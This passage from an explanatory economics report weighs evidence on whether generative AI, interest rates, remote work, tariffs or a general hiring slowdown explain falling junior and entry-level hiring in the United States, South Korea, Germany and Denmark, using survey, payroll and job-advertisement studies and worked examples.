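Hosseini and Lichtinger found that in early 2023 adopters began posting fewer job advertisements than other firms. If adopters had hired fewer juniors because they couldn't find them, they would probably have kept advertising. However, the advertisement data don't show seniority and start only in late 2021.

Raymond and Dillon found that firms advertised fewer technical jobs after their contract reviews but left each advertisement up for about as long as before. Firms struggling to find candidates would probably have left them up longer. Both results suggest the firms wanted fewer people.

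Job advertisements are a much less reliable count of hires. According to Lodefalk (2026), a widely shared chart shows that American job openings have fallen by more than 30% since November 2022, while share prices have risen by more than 70%. Some people attribute both changes to AI, but openings were unusually plentiful in 2022, during the labor shortages that Peng and Walker described, and employers may since have withdrawn vacancies they couldn't fill.

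AI can also produce the opposite error, in which job advertisements hold steady while hiring falls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton, which found that generative AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs with less intention of filling them.

The content of junior jobs can also change. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) divides changes in the AI exposure of job postings into three parts: shifts in hiring between kinds of jobs, the redesign of jobs to involve different tasks, and the interaction of the two when both happen in the same kind of job. All three contributed to the change in junior postings. In some groups of jobs, employers advertised more junior positions while making the work less exposed to AI, and in others they advertised fewer while the work became more exposed. A count of junior postings would not show these changes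 in the work.

### An economy that hires little and fires little

The fall in hiring goes far beyond young people in exposed occupations. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for December 2025, hires were only about 3.3% of employment, and layoffs and discharges were about 1.1%. Irwin reported much the same rates for October 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this kind of labor market "low hire, low fire" and find it at every age in their payroll data.

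The average monthly hiring rate also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot during Raymond and Dillon's study, from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024, a drop of one third. Some of these firms may have used other AI tools, but Copilot had little competition among large companies at the time.

Raymond and Dillon estimate that at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 comes from a contraction across technical occupations as a whole, separate from the effect of adopting Copilot. Young programmers would thus have faced a much worse market even if no firm had bought Copilot. They would also have felt it mainly through reduced hiring, so the fact that juniors lost out through reduced hiring is not in itself a sign that AI was responsible.

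## Why junior work might be easier to automate

Experts told CBS News that younger workers are being squeezed because AI can automate entry-level roles more easily than senior ones. If they are right, AI should reduce junior hiring even in a healthy economy. But AI could also reduce junior hiring without being especially good at junior work. Seniors who use AI may need fewer assistants, dismissing people may cost more than leaving posts empty, or employers may not yet know what staff they will need.

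### Four reasons to hire fewer juniors

The experts' explanation is that beginners do a lot of work that somebody can write instructions for and easily check, such as looking things up, summarizing documents and writing simple code. Experienced people rely more on tacit knowledge, which they have picked up on the job and can't easily put into words. *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment*, a Bank of Korea paper by Oh and Han (2025), argued that AI easily replaces codified, routine tasks but assists people whose work depends on tacit knowledge or social skills. It found that youth employment fell less in industries where AI was more likely to assist people.

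American job advertisements don't obviously fit this explanation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* scored the tasks in 9.4 million of them for exposure to AI, and senior jobs scored higher on average than junior ones. But the average covers the whole economy, and many beginners work in places like shops. An advertisement for a junior retail sales associate scored 0.07 out of 1, while one for a senior technical consultant scored 0.87. A task counts as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, even if a person still has to do the rest, so a high score for a senior job may mean that AI greatly helps the person doing it.

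That help could itself lead to juniors losing their jobs. A lawyer who used to give research to a trainee can now give it to AI and check the answer. If junior hiring has fallen mainly because AI complements seniors in this way, employers should want more seniors as well as fewer juniors. On the American job site Indeed, senior postings rose by 18% over the past year while entry-level postings fell slightly, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by 최 (2026) in *AI 확산에 미국 고용시장 양극화…신입은 줄고 베테랑 몸값은 뛰어*. These figures fit that explanation, but the postings don't show whether the seniors will use AI in place of assistants.

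Juniors could lose out whatever their tasks, because leaving posts empty is cheaper and less visible than dismissing people. A Bank of Korea official blamed the high cost of replacing workers, from legal protection to retraining, for concentrating the burden on the young (홍, 2026, *AI에 밀리고 경력직에 치이고⋯저임금 일자리 내몰린 청년들*). The bank also found that stronger job protection generally goes with lower youth employment (Jun, 2026, *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality*).

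But a reluctance to dismiss current staff hurts all applicants, including experienced ones. It doesn't explain why Raymond and Dillon found a large fall in the hiring of junior software engineers but no overall fall in the hiring of experienced ones.

Finally, CBS News described some companies as delaying recruitment. Waiting can be sensible even when hiring now would be profitable. Suppose that hiring and training a junior costs $20,000, and that there is a 50% chance that AI will take over the work within a year and make the post worthless. Otherwise, the junior will bring in $60,000 more than they are paid.

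hire now: ½ × $60,000 − $20,000 = $10,000

wait a year: ½ × ($50,000 − $20,000) = $15,000

Even if the delay costs the employer $10,000 of the benefit, as in the second line, waiting is better because the employer avoids paying to train someone for work that is about to disappear.

The South Korean internet company Naver may be an example. It had recruited new staff through an open competition every year since 2019, but hadn't held one in 2026 by late September. It was reviewing what kind of people it wanted and how to hire them amid the upheaval from AI, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] "AI 때문에"⋯네이버·카카오 '신입 채용 절벽' 현실화하나*. Its rival Kakao had no firm plans either, but it was about to split into two companies, which could by itself explain the delay.

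The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Junior posts most at risk | Experienced workers | Later on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task content | Those made up of routine, checkable tasks | Lose some tasks but mostly keep their jobs | The old posts don't return |
| Complementarity | Those that mainly assist a senior | Employers want more of them | Experienced people become scarce |
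| Adjustment cost | Any that fall vacant | Current staff are safe, but outside applicants lose out | Hiring partly recovers once the workforce is small enough |
| Waiting | Any with an uncertain future | Hiring for uncertain senior posts also pauses | Hiring resumes or ends when employers decide |

Employers can have several of these reasons at once. They may also keep their entry-level posts but ask more of the people who fill them, so that real beginners can't get the jobs. Rost and Stephany (2026) call this raising of requirements "seniorisation". Their paper, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cites research by Westby and colleagues, who found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT came out, and that the remaining junior vacancies asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication.

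### How managers choose between AI and a beginner

Rost and Stephany tested the importance of task content directly, with an experiment on German managers. They added the experiment to a quarterly business survey that ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, sends to chief executives. They contacted 11,748 firms in the summer of 2026, and 1,435 eligible firms answered. The eligible firms all had at least five employees and were in manufacturing or in the information economy, which includes IT services, media agencies and tax consultants.

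Rost and Stephany asked every manager to imagine that their company needed extra long-term capacity for tasks that entry-level employees typically do. They randomly assigned each firm one of two versions of this scenario. In one, which 730 firms answered, the tasks were standardized and clearly structured, such as maintaining data or handling recurring customer enquiries. In the other, which 705 firms answered, tasks such as preparing individual recommendations required professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. The managers then rated how likely their company would be to use AI for these tasks instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

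The average rating for standardized tasks was 3.21, slightly toward the likely side of the midpoint. For complex tasks, it was 0.54 points lower, after adjusting for differences between the firms and managers. Managers also rated human review of AI's work as more important for complex tasks, but only by 0.15 points, because they already rated it 4.32 for standardized ones.

Rost and Stephany conclude that junior status alone doesn't determine whether AI can replace someone, because the work juniors do also matters. Both versions were about an entry-level hire and neither involved a dismissal, so neither status nor the cost of dismissal can explain the difference between them. This is good evidence that managers consider the task, as the experts' explanation requires.

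But it doesn't show that the task matters more than junior status, because Rost and Stephany asked managers only about junior employees. To compare the two, they would also have had to ask some managers about using AI instead of an experienced employee for the same tasks. If managers were just as willing to do that, juniors would be vulnerable only because they do more of the routine work. If they were less willing, being junior would be a disadvantage in itself.

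The managers were also answering a hypothetical question, and half a point on a five-point scale can't be converted into a number of hires. The average leaves out managers who ticked only "We already do this", including some at the firms that had gone furthest. There can't have been many such managers, since 1,371 of the 1,435 gave a rating.

Managers who often used AI themselves, or whose firms used more kinds of it, were more willing to choose it over a new employee. However, the difference in willingness between standardized and complex tasks was not significantly different among these managers. Unfamiliarity with AI is therefore probably not the only reason managers are reluctant to give it complex work.

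The survey gives less support to complementarity. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced people too, though not as much as their hiring of beginners. If they wanted more senior staff to supervise AI, they should have expected their hiring of experienced people to increase.

### When AI makes beginners more productive

There is a good argument that AI should help juniors get hired. If AI raises a beginner's productivity more than an expert's, the beginner becomes better value for money.

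The best-known evidence is an older field study of customer-support workers by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) recounts that an AI assistant raised average productivity in the study, with much larger gains for novices than for experienced workers. The study's researchers thought the tool was partly spreading the best workers' practices to everyone else.

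More recent work by Bank of Korea researchers found a similar pattern. AI saved South Korean workers 3.9% of their working time, or about an hour and a half a week, with larger savings for lower-skilled workers, according to Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output*. But the researchers found that people who saved time didn't produce more. Lower-skilled workers also aren't necessarily juniors, so this is only indirect evidence about beginners.

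Even a large rise in productivity needn't lead to more hiring. At the London advertising agency Catalyst, one junior with AI now handles five client accounts that used to need a small team, according to The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026). That junior is now far more valuable, but the agency needs fewer people unless it wins more clients.

Suppose a company employs only juniors, and AI makes each of them 25% more productive. If the amount of work stays the same, the company needs 20% fewer juniors, because 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. But each piece of work also costs the company 20% less. If it lowers its prices by 20% and customers buy over 25% more, it needs more juniors than before.

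Most companies employ seniors too, so it also matters whether juniors can take over some of the seniors' work. If wages don't change and lower costs lead to lower prices, the effect of a small rise in juniors' productivity is roughly:

% change in junior jobs = (s × ε + (1 − s) × σ − 1) × % change in juniors' productivity

Here s is the juniors' share of the company's costs, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when prices fall by 1%. σ measures how easily the company can use juniors in place of seniors. It is the percentage by which the ratio of junior to senior work rises when junior work becomes 1% cheaper relative to senior work. The −1 is there because the company needs fewer people to do the same amount of work.

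Suppose juniors account for 20% of a company's costs and ε is 2, so customers respond strongly to lower prices. A 10% rise in juniors' productivity then reduces the number of junior jobs by about 2% if σ is 0.5, but increases it by about 6% if σ is 1.5. When juniors are a small part of a company's costs, the number of junior jobs depends much more on whether juniors can do seniors' work than on how many extra customers lower prices attract.

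The argument from novices' productivity is weakest here, because a beginner who writes reports faster is not a substitute for someone who knows when a report is wrong. Cheney Hamilton of the research firm Bloor told The News International that AI raises what a junior can produce but not the ability to spot errors in the output. If that is right, σ stays low in work where mistakes are expensive, and companies still need seniors to check it.

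Demand for customer support is also unlikely to grow, since few customers will ask for more help just because each answer costs the company less. Goldman found that employment in American call centers is already well below trend. An occupation can therefore need fewer and fewer novices even when they are the workers who gain the most from AI.

The formula also assumes that somebody has to work with the AI. Samil Oh, the Bank of Korea economist who wrote the 2025 paper with Han, said AI can greatly increase young people's productivity, but that this "also means they can be replaced by AI", according to The Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026). If a tool can bring a beginner close to an expert's standard, it may need only a little improvement to do the work alone.

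### Software hiring in South Korea

South Korea is a useful place to study these explanations because its workers took up AI early. By mid-2025, 51.8% of Korean workers used it for work, according to a survey that Oh and Han cite.

The Bank of Korea found that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than in June 2022, and that industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the loss. Youth employment in computer programming fell by 16.6%. People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, 173,000 of them in the exposed industries. Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026) reported that youth employment fell most where employers used AI to automate work and less where they used it to assist people.

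This pattern fits both task content and complementarity. It fits adjustment cost less well, because young people also lost jobs they already had. In the exposed industries, 49,000 young people lost their jobs over the past four years, up from 37,000 in 2016–2019, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026). The bank cautioned that South Korea's shrinking population may have contributed significantly to the pattern, and Oh described AI as accelerating a trend that had already begun.

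For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six experienced software engineers and eight students or recent graduates who hoped to enter the field. In the interviews, held in March 2026, the experienced engineers described using AI for coding, debugging and documentation that they would once have passed to a junior. One, the founder of a start-up, had dismissed many of his junior engineers in the second half of 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". He couldn't think of anything that a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (less than $100).

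An engineer at a large company disagreed. He said he could now do most of the juniors' tasks himself, but the juniors at his company were still doing much the same work as before, with AI as an extra tool. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programs may protect juniors in large companies, while a start-up gives each task to whichever person or AI tool does it most cheaply. They found their 14 interviewees through their own contacts, and 14 is too few to test this idea.

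A government survey supports the difference between small and large employers but casts doubt on AI as the cause. 최 (2026) reported in *100인 미만 기업, AI에 일자리 직격탄...AI 도입률 5배 ↑·신입 채용 비중 ↓* that at firms with fewer than 100 employees, the share of planned software hires that were entry-level fell from 44.4% in 2023 to 24.2% in 2025. At firms with 1,000 or more, it rose from 71.7% to 75.6%. Only 9.1% of the small firms had adopted AI by 2025, compared with 67.3% of the large ones. If AI adoption were the main reason for avoiding beginners, we would expect the large firms to have turned away from them first.

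The small firms' planned entry-level software hires rose from 1,072 to 3,397 over the two years, while their planned hires of experienced people rose from 1,339 to 10,626. A small firm that starts to build its own software has a reason to want experienced people, because it has nobody to train beginners. The survey leaves out companies that make and sell software, so their hiring plans may be different.

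### Who trains the next seniors

If every company prefers to hire people someone else has trained, there will eventually be too few experienced people. Routine work used to reduce this problem because it helped pay for training.

In an invented example, an employer pays a junior software engineer $120,000 over two years. The junior does routine work that would otherwise cost $110,000, so training the junior costs the employer only $10,000. If AI can then do the same work for $10,000, the junior saves the employer only $10,000, and the cost of training rises to $110,000.

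Once trained, the engineer will be worth $150,000 more to employers than their pay. But the engineer has an even chance of leaving for a rival as soon as the training ends, so the first employer can expect to gain only $75,000. That more than covered the training when it cost $10,000, but it doesn't cover the $110,000 it costs now. Each employer therefore does better by not training anyone, although employers as a group would gain $40,000 from every junior they trained.

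Juniors could in principle solve the problem by accepting lower pay while they learn, but there is little sign of this so far. The Stanford team found no obvious link between AI exposure and the starting pay of young new hires. Oh and Han found no clear effect on wages in South Korea, which they attribute to pay adjusting slowly.

The start-up founder whom Yu and Moon interviewed asked, "Who is going to become the next senior?" and said nobody had a solution. He said his generation can judge whether AI's output is right because they have twenty years' experience, and he expected the next generation to be unable to do so. People in his position feel little urgency about this, he explained, because a shortage of people with that judgment would make those who already have it more valuable.

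Universities may not make up for the lost training. All eight students and graduates told Yu and Moon that they could now get good results without the struggle that coursework used to involve. One did his assignments without AI at first, but gave in when classmates who used it were getting nearly perfect scores. He got the same grade in two similar courses, but felt he had learned much more in the one where he hadn't relied on ChatGPT. Sisodia describes a similar danger in finance, where a beginner's output can improve faster than their ability to work without AI.

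Employers might still train enough beginners to avoid a shortage of experienced workers. Oh doubts that companies will keep undermining their supply of talent for short-term savings, and large South Korean firms still plan to fill most of their software posts with beginners. Large companies have more reason to train people because they have more senior posts to offer them later. A shortage would also matter less if AI came to do senior work too, but experience would then no longer protect workers from automation.

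Oh proposes that the government subsidize training and mentoring instead of hiring. Employers can collect a hiring subsidy even if the new employee learns nothing. A training subsidy would compensate them for the part of the training's benefit that goes to rivals. In the example, a subsidy of more than $35,000 per junior would make training worthwhile again.

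## Other explanations for weak junior hiring

Even if AI does junior work well, employers may have cut junior hiring for some other reason. Interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom all affected office jobs around the time ChatGPT came out, so the order of events matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | The pandemic begins and many office workers start working from home |
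| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts raising interest rates |
| March–April 2022 | Job advertisements in the most AI-exposed occupations peak |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI lets companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software |
| August 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with data protection for companies |
| Early 2025 | US tariff policy shifts |

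### When hiring began to fall

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) is the source for both the date of the peak in advertisements and the example of a one-year hiring freeze. Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer. They analyzed more than 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure scores as the Stanford team. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, advertisements fell sharply through the rest of 2022, although ChatGPT did not come out until late that year.

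They also doubt that employers could have reacted to AI fast enough to explain the employment figures. In the Stanford team's 2025 data, almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before ChatGPT Enterprise existed. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services.

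This argument is strong for 2022 and 2023, and the Stanford team concedes part of it. It is much weaker for the decline that continued until mid-2026, when employers had better AI tools and more time to adopt them.

Using government records, Tucker found that hiring of 22-to-24-year-olds in industries exposed to AI dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. A stricter test, which also compares young workers with older ones, gave some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Tucker suggests that remote work or rising education among workers in exposed occupations might explain this. But hiring of young people, including hiring to replace people who had left, still fell abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries when ChatGPT came out.

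None of the explanations easily accounts for an abrupt fall in junior hiring in late 2022. Employers had hardly had time to start using chatbots for work, and interest rates had already been rising for eight months, so they don't readily explain a sudden drop. Some employers may have paused recruitment while they found out what ChatGPT could do, in which case AI reduced hiring before it replaced any workers.

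Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this wasn't good news for juniors, because the rate is hires divided by employment and employment had shrunk. The firm in the earlier example had 100 juniors and hired 24 a year, a rate of 24%. After it cut hiring to 16 a year, the number of juniors eventually settled at 67, which brought the rate back to 24% even though the firm was still hiring a third fewer people.

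Recent graduates as a group were also losing their employment advantage before ChatGPT. According to the research group Employ America, their employment rate was 12.1 percentage points above that of all workers in the summer of 2021. This lead shrank by 0.6 points before ChatGPT's release and by another full point in the year after it. Employ America argues from this that AI is not to blame, but by its figures the lead shrank about twice as fast after the release. Something seems to have sped up the older trend, but it could have been higher interest rates as easily as AI.

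### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make borrowing to expand more expensive, and employers that aren't expanding need fewer recruits. If rates were the cause, hiring should have begun to fall in spring 2022, fallen most in the occupations most sensitive to borrowing costs, and picked up as rates came down.

The starting date fits the interest-rate explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that occupations exposed to AI are sensitive to interest rates because of the industries their workers are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell more sharply than others in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

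Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations and found that those most exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity reduced the youngest workers' employment shortfall only from 17.9 points to 17.8.

Both teams rely on the same 2020 paper, by Gregor Zens and two co-authors. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that interest-rate shocks hit people in easily automated jobs harder. But the paper came out before ChatGPT, and the jobs older software could automate aren't necessarily the ones exposed to language models. The Stanford team controlled for interest rates using the paper's estimates for each occupation, which describe the years before 2020, mainly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't distinguish young workers from old. A control this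 rough could leave the shortfall almost unchanged even if interest rates contributed to it.

Tucker's estimate is more useful because it puts an upper limit on the effect. Interest-rate shocks through 2023 may have caused up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025, but they didn't explain the rapid fall in hiring. The third prediction also fails, since the gap in the Stanford data kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

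The effects of interest rates and AI are easier to separate in Sweden, where the central bank started raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers writing in ProMarket reasoned that if interest rates were responsible, job advertisements should have started falling in the spring, and if AI was responsible, only after November and mainly in occupations exposed to AI. They found little evidence of a ChatGPT effect in the advertisements, but they also found that exposed employers had hired fewer young people. Interest rates may have reduced the total number of vacancies while AI changed who filled them.

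### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. If this alone explained weak junior hiring, the decline would be largely confined to technology and would have stopped once employment had returned to normal. In the payroll data, the gap is nearly as large when technology firms are excluded, and it kept widening after young workers in exposed occupations had lost their pandemic employment gains.

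A change in tax law made software development more expensive in the same period. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research and development, including software, in the year they spent the money. This might well have discouraged them from hiring programmers, but it can't explain a decline that persists when the Stanford team leaves out both technology firms and computer occupations.

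High-tech industries also employ a small share of workers, about 5.6% of all American workers and about 10% of the college-educated workforce in 2026, according to *Class of 2026*, a series by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions. The end of the tech boom is a good explanation for some of what happened to young programmers, especially in 2022 and 2023, but not for the trouble in other jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service.

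### Tariffs and uncertainty

CBS News mentioned geopolitical tensions, shifting tariffs and general uncertainty as pressures on hiring. An employer who doesn't know what imported parts will cost next year has a reason to put off recruiting, and can do so without dismissing anyone. Uncertainty can therefore produce the pattern Keum described, in which layoffs rise little and most of the harm falls on people who haven't been hired yet.

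The shifts in tariff policy came too late to explain most of the weakness in junior hiring, though. In the ADP payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had already fallen 13 points behind by 2024. Tariffs should also hurt businesses that make or move goods more than they hurt accountants. That would narrow the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, because warehouse laborers are in the least exposed group.

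Tariffs and uncertainty are a better explanation for the weakening in young people's employment over the year to mid-2026. Their employment also weakened in the occupations least exposed to AI, where AI is an unlikely cause. But none of these studies isolates the effect of tariffs, so other causes are possible.

### A slowdown that hits newcomers first

American employers are hiring few people of any age. Hiring rates in mid-2026 were 2% above the previous year's near-record lows but 8% below their pre-pandemic level, according to Hershbein's *New Hires Quality Index continues to climb*.

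In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue that this lack of hiring, which hurts newcomers most, is the main reason for young people's difficulties. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of 18-to-24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points and their unemployment rate rose by 3.5 points. The share of people aged 25 to 64 with a job hardly changed.

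A second article, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), estimates how much of the change five factors could account for. The table gives its results for recent college graduates, in percentage points, with the five factors added together.

| Factor | Share with a job | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | −2.64 | +2.20 |
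| More openings that require AI skills | −0.79 | +1.68 |
| Contraction of manufacturing | +2.22 | −1.60 |
| Change in foreign-born population | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Change in women's federal employment | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| All five | −1.06 | +2.18 |
| Actual change | −3.23 | +1.98 |

Fewer job openings make the largest contribution, but this is weak evidence against AI as an explanation. If an employer withdraws a vacancy because AI can do the work, the model counts it under fewer job openings, as it would if the employer were short of customers. The AI factor measures the number of advertisements that ask for skills such as machine learning. It can show that graduates do worse where employers want those skills, but not that AI has taken over the graduates' work.

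The five factors together account for only a third of the fall in graduates' employment. The results also suggest that the contraction of manufacturing helped graduates find jobs, which is hard to believe.

Comparing graduates with other young people might be more informative, because graduates are much more likely to work in exposed occupations. EPI reports that unemployment has risen in both groups over the past three years and concludes that AI is probably not the driving force. The St. Louis Fed's figures are more mixed. Unemployment rose by 2.0 percentage points among recent graduates and only 0.2 points among newcomers with no more than a high school diploma. Yet it rose by 12.8 points among Black newcomers with no more than a high school diploma, an increase that AI exposure explains poorly.

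A general slowdown can explain why young people suffer more than older ones, but the gap the Stanford team found is between young people in exposed occupations and young people in other occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet explain this gap by noting that job advertisements fell most in exposed occupations and that a fall in hiring quickly shrinks the 22-to-25 group, as in their example of a hiring freeze.

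The effect could be large enough. Suppose that everybody joins an occupation at 22 and stays, so that each year's recruits make up a quarter of the 22-to-25 group. Exposed occupations then start hiring 21% fewer people than they would have if they had kept pace with other occupations:

gap after one year = 21% × ¼ ≈ 5%

gap by June 2026 = 21% × (3.6 ÷ 4) ≈ 19%

Here 3.6 is the number of years since ChatGPT came out. The result matches the Stanford team's headline figure even though no employer in the example has singled out beginners.

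The argument fails if employers cut hiring of beginners more than hiring of experienced people in the same occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet found no such difference in job advertisements. Junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and the junior ones stabilized sooner. But the data come from the company Lightcast, which classes a job as junior or senior only if the advertisement makes the level clear, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. Lightcast puts all other jobs in an intermediate category, which probably includes many people's first jobs.

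Studies of actual hiring do find a difference between junior and senior workers. Raymond and Dillon found that firms with access to Copilot cut hiring of junior software engineers far more than hiring of experienced ones, and Tucker found the abrupt fall among young workers relative to older ones. In the ADP data, employers hired too few young people in exposed jobs to replace those who would normally leave, which wasn't true of other groups. Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument probably explains part of the gap, but given these findings, it is unlikely to explain all of it.

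### Remote work

Harvard economist David Deming also dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release, but he suspects that remote work caused it, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, points out that remote work can slow learning on the job and so make young recruits less valuable. If remote work is the cause, junior hiring should fall in jobs that people can do from home, whether or not AI can do them too.

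Researchers at the New York Fed found such a pattern. In jobs that people can do remotely, younger workers' unemployment rate rose by one percentage point while older workers' fell slightly, according to Higher Ed Dive. LAist reported that exposure to AI didn't explain the divergence in unemployment between 2022 and 2024. Lambert and Schindler, who studied online professional profiles, likewise found that remote work could account for the falling share of juniors among new hires in AI-exposed jobs.

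The Stanford team got a different result. When they controlled for how often employers offer remote work in each occupation, the shortfall for the youngest workers shrank only from 17.9 points to 15.2. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that can't easily be done from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists. The team then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler identified juniors by role and the Stanford team by age.

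Deming's timing doesn't fit remote work perfectly either, because remote work spread in 2020, two years before junior hiring began to fall. Labor shortages may have hidden its effect until then. Its effect will remain hard to separate from AI's because many occupations are exposed to both, and companies that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

### Graduates' unemployment in summer 2026

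Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that graduates entering the workforce in 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked whether anything like this had happened. They used Current Population Survey data up to August 2026 on people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer studying.

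Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because so many people leave college at once. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared summers only with other summers. They thought that 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for its effect on graduates to show. They compared that year with the previous four because economists disagree about when such an effect would have begun and the pandemic distorted the earlier figures.

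Graduates' unemployment rose in June 2026 and began to ease in July and August, as it usually does. It did not spike compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Either increase might have been a sign of a problem specific to new graduates.

The official unemployment rate generally counts people without work only if they have looked for a job in the past four weeks, so it could miss graduates who are discouraged, are moving house or haven't started looking. Fairlie and Wu added everyone who said they wanted a job, a group they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in summer 2026. They also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to an occupation's AI exposure or suitability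 for remote work, and reported some evidence of a link with remote work.

These results count heavily against the idea that AI has caused mass unemployment among graduates. They are compatible with the payroll findings, though, because a graduate who can't get one kind of job can take another. In an invented example, 1,000 graduates look for work each year:

| | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Unemployed |
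|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 340 | 60 |
| After | 500 | 440 | 60 |

Employment in exposed occupations falls by 17%, while unemployment stays at 6%. Someone who trained as an analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu's study leaves out students, so graduates who go back to college because they can't find suitable work don't raise its unemployment figures either.

The baseline includes the summers of 2024 and 2025, so if AI had already raised graduates' unemployment in those years, 2026 would look normal in comparison. Most of the gap in the payroll data had opened by July 2025.

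A survey can also miss a moderate change. If it reached 1,000 graduates each summer and about 8% were unemployed, the rate would have to rise about 1.9 percentage points above the average of the previous four summers for the increase to be statistically significant. A one-point rise would matter to many graduates, but a survey of that size couldn't reliably detect it.

However, Cleveland Fed research by Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater AI exposure, especially among young workers. People in these occupations weren't losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. This agrees with Keum's claim about hiring and with Irwin and Brown (2026), who suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring without yet raising overall unemployment.

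Kaymak measured from late 2022, while Fairlie and Wu compared one summer with the previous four. Both findings can be right if most of the deterioration came before 2026. The studies also covered different people, since unemployment figures by occupation tend to miss graduates who have never had a job.

### Studies that find no loss of jobs overall

Several other studies, summarized by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in June 2026, found no harm from AI, but most weren't designed to detect a fall in junior hiring. Using American data through 2024, Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew more in sectors more exposed to AI. An earlier version of their work also found declines where AI substitutes more directly for workers, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. A sector can therefore gain jobs overall while AI removes some of the work in it.

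The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks AI's effects with the Current Population Survey, found little relationship between occupations' exposure to AI and changes in total employment. Its follow-up study accounted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and reached the same conclusion.

This is consistent with the Stanford payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. People aged 22 to 25 held about 7.4% of the jobs in that study's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Even if the whole 19% gap were jobs that would otherwise exist, it would be slightly under 1% of the sample's total employment, which a study of workers of all ages could easily miss.

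The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with an effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey about chatbots to government records of people's jobs and pay. They found that using chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. They also found that early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations, much as in the United States, but it had fallen just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage the use of AI as at those that did. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect a larger fall at the workplaces that encouraged it.

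The Danish evidence has two limits. The earnings result covers only people with jobs, so it can't show what happened to people who weren't hired. Employees also use chatbots without their employers' encouragement, so the two groups of workplaces are more alike than they appear. But the evidence is still a good reason to doubt that AI explains every such decline, since young Danes saw one even where employers weren't promoting AI.

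### How many firms use AI

Daco told CBS News that only about 10% of firms use AI to produce goods and services. If so few use it, AI may seem unlikely to have had much effect on hiring.

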